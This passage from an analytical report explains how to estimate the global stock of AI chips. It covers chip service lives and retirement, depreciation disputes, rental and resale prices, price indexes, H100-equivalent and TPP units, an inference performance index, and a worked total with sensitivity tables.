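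A working chip runs at about its original speed, and better software can make it more useful. Fortune (2025) reports that analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro gave this as one reason not to worry about ageing chips, with the A100 as their example. But software support eventually ends. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA programming platform in August 2025. These cards can still run older versions of CUDA, but their owners will find it harder to use new programs.

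### Retirement

The dates cloud companies publish for withdrawing old chips from rental are the clearest public evidence on retirement. Google and Microsoft both withdrew Nvidia's K80 after about seven years. Microsoft withdrew the V100 in September 2025 after seven and a half or eight years, and Google withdrew its last P100s in September 2026 after nine. Zeoli points out that none of these chips had stopped working.

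Eight years is closer to the maximum life than the mean, because a withdrawal date marks when the last chips of a model left the rental catalogue. Most of the V100s may have gone earlier. An Alphabet executive said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilisation, but this doesn't establish a mean life either, because it leaves out how many TPUs of that age Alphabet had already removed.

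The French supercomputer Jean Zay gives a better idea of a typical service life. Its operators run GPUs intensively for five to six years and then reuse them in less demanding roles for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The study assumes ten years in total. This may be longer than is typical for the industry, because a public research centre has less money for new chips than a hyperscaler. The claim that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years comes from a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect, according to Zeoli.

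Scarce electricity could lead data centres to retire chips sooner than they have in the past. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a data centre with limited power will replace old chips once new ones earn several times as much per kilowatt. In early September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. An H100 draws 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so by a rough comparison B200s earned 1.4 times as much per kilowatt as H100s ($6.75 an hour against $4.69).

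Replacing H100s with B200s would therefore have brought in about $2 more per kilowatt each hour, or $12,600 a year at 70% utilisation. A B200 costs $33,000–42,000, not including the server, so the extra rent would pay for the swap in about three years. An owner who could sell the H100s would recover the cost sooner, but those chips would keep running elsewhere and still count toward the world total.

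### Accounting lives

Companies publish one kind of service life in their annual reports, the number of years they expect to use their servers, and they spread the cost of the servers over that period. For the year to June 2026, Microsoft used two to six years for servers and network equipment. Hudson Labs, which extracts data from company filings, dates the last change to this estimate to July 2022, when Microsoft raised it from four years to six and credited software that made its equipment more efficient to operate. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an extension from 15 years to 25 for its data centre and office buildings, which CFO Dive reported does not cover the machines inside.

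Amazon raised the estimated useful life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them a year later. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the cut to faster technical progress, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation that year at $1.4 billion. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) gives six years for Google and five and a half for Meta.

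These figures are weaker evidence about AI chips than they look, because they also cover ordinary servers. US accounting rules also don't require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, which Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, regards as a bigger problem than the length of the assumed lives. Cooper also objects that a company that revises its estimate of an asset's life adjusts only future charges. Suppose a company depreciates a $60,000 server over six years, at $10,000 a year. If it decides after three years that the server will last only five, it leaves the earlier charges unchanged and spreads the remaining $30,000 over two years, which raises the annual charge to $15,000.

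### The dispute over six years

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the large cloud companies of assuming that their chips will last too long. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (Duprey 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*) and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry argued that this gives each one an economic life of only two or three years. For a chip that costs $40,000 with its share of the server, annual depreciation is $6,667 over six years or $13,333 over three, so assuming the longer life adds $6,667 a year to reported profit in the first three years.

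Nvidia responded in a memo to Wall Street analysts that A100s from 2020 were still running at high utilisation. Burry replied, in remarks that Webull reproduced, "Just because something is used does not mean it is profitable," and compared old GPUs to the planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush. In November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

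In December 2025 the rental market seemed to support Burry. Princeton CITP reported that H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, and argued that these prices barely covered operating costs. It expected Blackwell to make this worse. The table shows H100 rental prices before and after that date, using figures that Zeoli collected. It mixes spot prices (for short-term rentals at the current rate) with one-year contract prices, which are generally lower per hour.

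| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | market rate |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

Contract rents rose almost 40% between October and March, which surprised most of the industry. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier, and providers with no spare capacity of any type. One explanation is that freely downloadable models, which anyone can run on rented hardware, created new work for older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* makes that case, though Ornn has an interest in the GPU rental market because it sells data to it.

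Rents have stayed up since then, though the level depends on the measure. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 rental transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The prediction that Blackwell would wipe out demand for the H100 has so far been wrong, but that doesn't settle whether companies are depreciating their chips correctly. Duprey notes that today's rents reflect a shortage, which Nvidia's next generation could ease. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that a chip can still work even if its accounts are wrong or the investment hasn't paid off. Zeoli thinks six years is a reasonable life but that the yearly depreciation charges are wrong. By his figures, an H100 bought in 2023 earns half of the cash it will bring in over six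 years in the first two, when the accounts charge only a third of its cost.

Even if Burry is entirely right about profits, the number of working chips would hardly change. Owners will keep running a chip as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power and space, which Zeoli puts at about $0.40 an hour. The one-year rent for an H100, $2.35 an hour, would have to fall by 83% before an owner had reason to switch it off, unless the owner had a better use for the power.

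### Resale prices and official depreciation rates

Resale prices are even less consistent than rents. Barkr's index, which tracks what buyers pay for the same models over time, was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024. Barkr put a used H100 at $25,000–30,000 and an A100 at $10,000–15,000. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which used eBay listings from the same month, puts an A100 at $1,900. Part of the gap arises because the eBay price is for the 40-gigabyte version, and buyers pay heavily for memory. But Barkr also values GPUs for lenders who accept them as collateral, and an estimator should not take a depreciation rate from either source alone.

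Official statisticians have used similar data to set depreciation rates for computers. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has long listed office and computing machinery with a service life of seven years and a depreciation rate of 31% a year. EU KLEMS, a productivity database funded by the European Commission, uses 31.5% for computing equipment. The table compares these rates with those implied by the chip prices.

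| Evidence | Loss of value per year |
|---|---|
| US Bureau of Economic Analysis, office and computing machinery | 31% |
| EU KLEMS, computing equipment | 31.5% |
| V100 (16 GB) on eBay, 2018–2026 | 48% |
| A100 (40 GB) on eBay, 2020–2026 | 27% |
| A100 hourly rent, 2020–2026 | 18% |

The official rates fall within the range for chips, which supports using them to estimate a net stock. But they are a poor guide to how much computing the chips can do, because a rate of 31% includes the value a machine loses when better machines appear. Converting chips into H100-equivalents already accounts for newer chips being better, so subtracting 31% a year as well would count the older chips' obsolescence twice.

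Other agencies use a pattern that suits chips somewhat better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Australian Bureau of Statistics assume that a machine loses efficiency slowly at first and faster towards the end. For equipment, their formula is

E(s) = (L − s) ÷ (L − 0.5s),

where L is the service life and s the age. A machine with a six-year life still does 91% of its original work after one year and 50% after four.

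If chips work at full speed for six years and additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the true stock is 1.66 times the latest year's additions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's depreciation rate gives 1.38, which is 17% too low, and the slower-starting formula gives 1.55, which is 7% too low. If additions were flat, the two estimates would be 47% and 31% too low.

### When the service life matters

The effect of growth has a simple form. If additions grow by a factor g each year, the total number of chips ever sold grows by the same factor, so T years ago it was g^T times smaller. Every chip in that earlier total is now more than T years old, and every chip sold since is younger. The share of all chips ever sold that is older than T years is therefore

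g^(−T).

If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, chips older than four years make up 2.5^(−4), or 2.6%, of all chips added to date. Assuming a four-year service life removes that share from the total, while assuming a six-year life removes 0.4%. If additions are flat, the stock is one year's additions multiplied by the service life, so a six-year life gives a stock 50% larger than a four-year life.

| Growth in additions | Share older than 4 years | Share older than 6 years | Extra stock from a six-year life instead of four |
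|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 2 times a year | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| 1.5 times a year | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 1.2 times a year | 48% | 33% | 28% |
| Flat | depends on when sales began | depends on when sales began | 50% |

Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, but it doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because growth makes the error small. This is reasonable for computing capacity at present. Even if every chip failed after exactly three years, the total would be only about 7% too high at 2.5-fold growth a year, well within the uncertainty from chip prices. The method will stop working if growth slows, because a running total of sales never falls. After ten years of flat sales, the total would include ten years' worth of chips, while perhaps five years' worth would still be in service.

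Assumptions about how long chips stay in service affect counts of chips more than totals of computing capacity, because each generation is faster than the last and the number of chips therefore grows more slowly than capacity. Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, mostly from A100s. If all of it came from A100s sold at about $12,000 each, Nvidia sold about 900,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell chips were sold outside China through October 2025, so the A100s equal about 13% of that number. They equal only about 3% of the capacity, because an A100 has around a third of an H100's capacity and a Blackwell chip has about two and a half times as much as an H100. Whether those A100s are still running therefore matters much more to an inspector who has to find every chip than to someone adding up computing power.

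The growth rate also has to be that of the stock being measured. A company or country that can no longer buy new chips has an ageing stock even while the world total grows quickly, so a wrong service life would distort the estimate of its stock far more than the estimate of the world total.

### Where old chips go

Many chips remain in the world's stock after a hyperscaler disposes of them. Refurbishers test them and sell them to smaller cloud companies, which Hashrate Index describes as a regular way for hyperscalers to recover some of their money. Other chips stay where they are. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) observes that owners rarely move a rack once they have installed it. It also notes that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, which rent out GPUs, exclude GPU servers from the assets these companies may sell in the ordinary course of business. While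 those loans last, the chips are probably easier to track than chips whose owners are free to sell them.

A chip can keep working after its accounting life ends and its book value reaches zero. The V100 is an extreme case. By March 2026, a 16-gigabyte V100 sold for $60 when bought in batches, 99.4% below its original price, yet *DumpsterCluster* describes using such cards to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. A V100 has about an eighth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so roughly 8,000 V100s would match the theoretical speed of 1,000 H100s. The V100s would cost around $480,000, compared with $25–30 million for the H100s at Barkr's resale prices.

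The buyer would also need servers, fast connections between them and about 2.4 megawatts for the chips alone, more than three times what the H100s would draw. The 8,000 cards might be hard to find, and the V100's small memory and slow links would hamper large training runs. A buyer who cannot get newer chips may accept these drawbacks. An inventory that drops chips once their owners have written them off would leave out this entire cluster.

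## Putting different chips into one unit

By the estimates above, Nvidia and Google added about 5.8 million chips in 2024, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 3.6 million H100s. A conversion like this needs a weight for each chip model. National accountants infer the weights from prices, while engineers take them from the chips' specifications.

### Dividing spending by a price index

A statistical office usually knows how much businesses spent on computers but not how much computing they bought. It therefore divides spending by a price index for a fixed amount of performance. Suppose companies spend $10 billion on chips in each of two years, and the price per unit of performance falls 30% between them. In the first year's prices, the second year's purchases are worth $10 billion ÷ 0.7 = $14.3 billion, so companies bought 43% more computing for the same money.

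Errors in the price index compound. If spending stays flat for five years, a 30% annual fall in price implies about six times the original volume, while a 20% annual fall implies about three times.

The hard part is comparing prices when the products keep changing. A matched-model index follows the price of the same model from one period to the next and averages the changes over all models on sale in both periods. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. A simple version is

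ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + d(t),

where d(t) is a separate number for each year and captures the change in price that speed and memory don't explain. If d is 0.357 lower in the second year, a chip of given speed and memory costs e^(−0.357), or 70%, of what it did before.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis developed a hedonic price index for computers with IBM and adopted it in the mid-1980s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts server prices for the value of changes in components such as processors and memory. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2018) found that Amazon's quality-adjusted price for renting processors fell by about 7% a year between 2009 and 2016.

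Matched-model indexes understate price declines when a maker holds the price of an old chip steady and offers more performance for the money only in new chips. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel began doing this in the mid-2000s. The official US price index for processors then hardly fell, while their hedonic index fell by around 40% a year.

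Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia H100 or H200 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year. Over the same period, the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips rose 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36–66%), equivalent to a 33% annual fall in the price of performance. Almost none of this improvement happened before mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

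The estimated growth in chip volume depends heavily on the choice of price index. In constant 2025 dollars, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data grew 16-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60.1 billion. The H100's price fell 20% after inflation, so an index based on that chip alone gives a 20-fold rise in volume. An index of price per unit of performance gives a 40-fold rise.

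### When price stops tracking performance

A hedonic index assumes that buyers pay more for a chip because it does more. A matched-model index makes the same assumption if the statistician adds new models at their relative prices. But buyers of AI chips also pay more because of shortages, export rules and the maker's profit margin.

At the 2024 prices used above, an H20 cost $12,200, and a TPU v6e cost Google about $4,100. Price therefore counts one H20 as about three v6e chips, even though a v6e can do about six times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H20. Export rules raised what Chinese companies would pay for the H20, while Google pays its suppliers' margins, which are usually lower than Nvidia's. Shortages also distort price comparisons over time, as when H100 rental prices rose over the winter of 2025–26 although the chips were no faster.

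A price index is useful when a company discloses only its spending, but the estimate depends on which chips the company bought. At late-2025 prices, $1 billion bought the processing performance of about 38,000 H100s if a company spent it on H100s, 90,000 if it bought GB300s, and 226,000 if Google bought v6e TPUs. If the estimator already knows the number of chips of each model, specifications are a better basis than prices.

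### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Epoch AI defines H100-equivalents (H100e) as

number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's).

The 8-bit operations can be on integers (INT8) or on numbers with a fractional part (FP8). "Dense" means the chip does every multiplication. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second in its H100 data sheet, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. The dense figure is 1,979 trillion, so an estimator who compares one chip's dense speed with another's advertised speed will be wrong by a factor of two.

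A number stored in fewer bits is less precise, but a chip can process it faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit arithmetic makes a chip about ten times as fast. Epoch AI chose 8 bits for the H100e because AI companies now widely use that format to train and run models. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of who owned the most Nvidia chips and TPUs used 16 bits, so two figures in "H100-equivalents" may not be in the same unit.

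US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

One MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. With the factor of two, the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, as they do on data sheets. In practice, one can multiply the data sheet's dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

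| Chip | 8-bit speed relative to H100 | TPP | TPP relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.06 (from its 16-bit speed) | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

Epoch AI notes that the choice between these measures rarely matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The GB300, which made up more than half of the market by spending in the last quarter of 2025, is an exception. Nvidia raised the chip's 4-bit speed to 15,000 trillion operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is 50% higher than the GB200's while its H100e is the same.

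H100e and TPP also weight old chips differently. For a chip without 8-bit support, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit speed instead. The 8,000 second-hand V100s in the previous section therefore count as only about 500 H100e, although they match 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and in TPP.

### The H100 and the H20

Both measures leave out memory, which is where the H20 does best. The figures in this table come from Nvidia's data sheets.

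| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 0.15 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 1.20 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.19 |
| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.00 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. How much it matters depends on the task. A language model handles a request in two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes in detail. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It can use each number it fetches from memory for thousands of words, so its speed is limited by how fast it does arithmetic. In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip must read the model's parameters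 from memory again for every token, so its speed is usually limited by bandwidth.

Engineers often assume that a computing step takes as long as the slower of its two parts, doing the arithmetic or moving the data. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends this kind of "roofline" analysis for judging how well a chip suits a workload. The analysis is easy to apply to the H20.

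A model with 20 billion parameters of 8 bits each would fit on either chip. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 40 billion in total. Reading the parameters means moving 20 GB, but the chip can read them once and use them for every user it is serving at that moment.

| Task | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process a prompt of 8,000 tokens | 162 ms | 1,081 ms | 0.15 |
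| Write one token for 1 user | 6.0 ms | 5.0 ms | 1.19 |
| Write one token for each of 100 users | 6.0 ms | 13.5 ms | 0.44 |
| Write one token for each of 400 users | 8.1 ms | 54.1 ms | 0.15 |

For a single user who sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the H100 and the H20 finish in almost the same time, about 6.1 seconds. For 100 such users together, the H100 takes 22 seconds and the H20 takes 122.

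These figures leave out the data that the AI model stores about each user's conversation. The chip has to read that data separately for every user, so longer conversations bring the H20's weight back up. The figures also assume that both chips reach their rated speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 tests of Nvidia chips, it estimated that they reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth. With those percentages, the H20's weight in the 100-user row rises from 0.44 to 0.96.

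The roughly 960,000 H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024 equal 144,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and 1.15 million by memory bandwidth. The first figure is the better guide to training, which, like prefill, processes many tokens at once. For running a finished model, the right figure lies between the two, and no single specification determines where. The choice of measure most affects estimates for China, which bought nearly all of these chips.

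### The Inference Performance Index

To address this problem, Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of arithmetic speed. "Inference" means running a trained model. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index estimates how much work a chip can do on a fixed workload and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

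Fixing the workload is essential because the workload affects whether arithmetic or moving data limits speed. Epoch AI's earlier model, from May 2026, covered Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 GB200s, with 8,000 tokens in each prompt and 1,000 in each answer. For a batch of B users, arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds and moving data takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. A rack can do both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. With fewer than about 870 users, moving data is slower. With 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic becomes the slower one at only 130 users.

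Epoch AI then estimated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, a 40-fold difference.

The new index focuses on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps and repeatedly refers back to a long record of what it has done. SemiAnalysis explains that this work puts heavy demands on memory and networks because servers reuse the same stored context and have to move it to wherever the next step runs.

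In Li's index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on these workloads, according to Nexithon Technologies, although the GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Part of the gap comes from networking. The index gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server. The two chips use the same generation of silicon, but far more chips can exchange data at high speed in the rack.

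These weights change the measured growth of the world's stock. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agentic capacity per H100e therefore rose by about 77% in a year, because the mix of chips changed. By the index, 1,000 GB300s can run ten times as many agents as 2,500 H100s, although both groups count as 2,500 H100e.

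This result differs from Epoch AI's own view in May that inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year, no faster than arithmetic capacity. The earlier model assumed that every chip was in a 72-chip rack and did not calculate communication between chips separately, so it left out the gain from moving out of eight-chip servers. That omission probably explains much of the difference.

### How far to trust a factor of 25

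In other tests, new chips have gained far more than their arithmetic speed suggests, though the size of the gain varies widely. A summary on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki reports that, in SemiAnalysis's tests, Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation, depending on how quickly users need answers. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 delivers up to 20 times the performance per megawatt of an H200. That figure comes from an Artificial Analysis test that replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Since a GB300 draws more power than an H200, the gain per chip was even larger.

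A single machine's performance can also vary widely with the number of requests it handles at once. In November 2026, MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, published figures for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Buyers who want fast answers would therefore value the same rack very differently from buyers who want cheap ones.

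Software and storage can matter as much as the chip. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran eight B300s on recorded coding sessions. Adding shared storage for old context raised output 3.7-fold, because the chips no longer had to process the same material again. WEKA sells that kind of storage, so the result may be near the favourable end. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* collects measurements in which one change to a system multiplied output by 1.9 (more bandwidth) to 19 (better software) while the chip's arithmetic speed stayed the same.

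An inference index may therefore need new weights whenever software improves or people use models differently. That is acceptable for estimating how many agents the world can run today, but it would be awkward in a treaty, because new weights could put a country over its limit even if it had acquired no more chips.

Specifications stay fixed, but comparing chips by them assumes that all chips reach the same share of their rated speed. Suppose two chips have the same rated 8-bit speed, but one reaches 50% of it in practice and the other, with poorer software, reaches 30%. H100e gives them equal weight, which overstates the second by two-thirds relative to the first. H100e also leaves out deliberate limits on networking. Nvidia's H800, an earlier chip for China, counts as one H100e because it has the H100's arithmetic speed, even though its links to other chips are less than half as fast.

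An estimator can correct for these differences, but should treat them separately from how often the chips are in use. A chip that reaches only 50% of its rated speed at full load has less capacity than its data sheet indicates, while idle time does not reduce a chip's capacity.

### Which unit for which question

| Question | Suitable unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much training could someone do? | H100e | Ignores networking and software |
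| Does a chip fall under a US export rule? | TPP | Ignores memory |
| How many AI agents could someone run? | Inference Performance Index | Changes with the workload and software |
| How many chips must an inspector find? | Number of chips, by model | Gives old and new chips equal weight |
| What did a known sum of money buy? | Spending divided by a price index | Shortages and margins distort prices |

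H100e is the best default for a world total. Its definition is simple, anyone can check it against a data sheet, and it suits training, the subject of many proposed rules. For running models, a second total based on memory bandwidth or the inference index is worth adding. The two totals can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. Over earlier decades, the bandwidth of individual chips improved more slowly than their arithmetic, so an estimator can't infer one from the other.

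Estimators should report the number of chips of each model beside the total, whichever unit they choose. Readers can then apply their own weights, or a better index once one is developed, without redoing the whole estimate. They can also see whether a total rose because companies bought more chips or because they switched to faster ones.

Total bandwidth is harder to estimate when sales figures combine different chip models. Nvidia's financial reports, for example, don't separate the H100 from the H200. This doesn't affect totals in H100e, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 76% more memory and higher bandwidth. To estimate the total bandwidth of chips shipped, Epoch AI had to reconstruct the H200's share of sales from six pieces of public evidence, including press reports of Nvidia's inventory and a cap on exports to China. It put the share at about 5%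 in the second quarter of 2024, 55% in the fourth and 85% at the start of 2025. With sales figures for each model, the calculation would have taken one multiplication per model.

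## A worked estimate of the world total and its error

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI last updated the sales data on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips* index page. An extrapolation further down gives a total of around 50 million by the end of 2026.

The number of chips sold by late 2025 also happens to be about 20 million, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* attributes roughly half of the chips and over 66% of the capacity to Nvidia. The average Nvidia chip therefore has about twice the capacity of the average chip from other makers.

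The table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. It uses a lower figure for Amazon to match the company's later disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

| Maker | Sold (million H100e) | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 9.6–13.4 | 66% |
| Google | 3.1 | 2.2–4.1 | 18% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 0.9–1.2 | 7% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 | 4% |
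| **Total** | **17.3** | **14.0–21.1** | |

The total is below 20 million mainly because the Nvidia data stops in late October 2025. Buyers spent $47.5 billion on GB200s and GB300s in the last quarter of that year. At $37,000 and $43,000 per chip, that comes to 2.9 million H100e, of which the table includes only 0.7 million. Adding the other 2.2 million raises the total to 19.5 million, and the missing weeks of Google and AMD sales account for most of the remaining gap.

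Each range runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for each chip and period. Amazon's range instead allows 10% either way on Trainium2 and 0.2–1 million older chips. Scaled up to the full 20 million, the world range is about 16–24 million, which is wider than a 90% interval would be if some of the errors cancelled.

### Two growth rates

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7–4.1), doubling every seven months. In October, it estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

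In its January analysis, Epoch AI describes its result as the growth of total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, as it did in October. The main difference is that the January fit includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly six-fold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100, while the October fit starts after that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests that the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations.

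The January rate may also be slightly too high, because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only begins in 2024. These makers account for a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024 in Epoch AI's own table, although Epoch AI expects the gap to matter little because it puts their share of production at the start of that year below 10%. If they'd had a quarter of the capacity in 2022 and 2023 too, the fitted growth rate would fall from 3.3 to about 3.0. Their earlier share was probably smaller, so the right figure is between the two.

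Growth in quarterly sales is also different from growth in the stock. Ignoring retirements, the stock grows each year by a factor of

1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year).

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. The two rates can differ much more. If makers sold as much in 2026 as in 2025, new installations would not grow, but the stock would still grow by more than 60%. Someone who reads that "compute growth has stopped" should check whether the claim refers to the stock or to new installations.

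### A vintage table

The following table is a small perpetual inventory for the end of 2025. The additions are round numbers chosen to sum to the published 20 million. For the first three years, the medians in Epoch AI's January table are closer to 0.3, 1.3 and 5.3 million. The retirement rates are guesses, and 50% is probably too high for 2022, because many A100s from that period are still available to rent.

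| Year of sale | Added (million H100e) | Retired by end of 2025 | Still in service (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.80 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 3% | 4.85 |
| 2025 | 12.5 | 0% | 12.50 |
| **Total** | **20.0** | **3%** | **19.40** |

Chips from 2025 make up 64% of what is left. If the price used for 2025 chips is 15% too low, the true total is 8% smaller. The same mistake for 2022 would change the total by less than 0.2%. An estimator should therefore spend most of their time on the latest year's prices and mix of models.

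The table also gives a rough figure for 2026. If additions grow 2.5-fold, makers will sell about 31 million H100e during the year, bringing the total sold to 51 million. The January rate of 3.3 would give a total of 61 million. The lower total is better supported because it uses the more recent trend, but the gap of 10 million is half the total sold by the end of 2025.

### Changing one input at a time

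Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the vintage table alone.

| Change | Total (million H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | |
| Weight GB300s by the Inference Performance Index | over 50 | over +170% |
| Count only running chips, two-quarter lag | 11.4 | −41% |
| Count only running chips, one-quarter lag | 15.4 | −21% |
| All prices 15% lower | 22.8 | +18% |
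| All prices 15% higher | 16.9 | −13% |
| Add untracked makers, at 10% of the total | 21.6 | +11% |
| Use TPP instead of 8-bit speed | 21.3 | +10% |
| No retirements | 20.0 | +3% |
| Twice the retirement rates | 18.8 | −3% |

The choice of unit has the largest effect. Makers had sold about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, which count as 3.8 million H100e by 8-bit speed but 37.5 million at the index's weight of 25. The row is only a crude illustration, because it assumes that all of them sit in 72-chip racks and leaves every other chip at its old weight. The gap isn't an error in the usual sense, since the two units measure different things, but comparing two totals without noticing that their units differ is misleading.

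Applying the lag also changes the estimate from a count of chips delivered, 19.4 million, to a count of chips running. That second total may be 15.4 million, but only if one quarter is the correct delay.

That leaves price as the largest source of error in the ordinary sense. Because the estimator divides by price, prices 15% lower add more chips than prices 15% higher remove. The table slightly overstates both effects, since the Amazon and Huawei counts don't depend on prices.

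Leaving out makers can only make the total too low. Epoch AI thinks the makers it omits account for less than 10% of the world's capacity, partly because people in the industry would be talking about any company that had reached AMD's scale. The figures it has for individual makers are small. Intel probably missed its target of selling 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100, and meeting it would have added only about 1% to the total. The Chinese designer Cambricon, which Epoch AI now includes, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip that year, or roughly 29,000 H100e.

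Service life comes last because few of the chips are old. Losing 3% of the 2025 chips would remove more capacity (0.375 million) than losing the remaining half of the 2022 chips (0.25 million).

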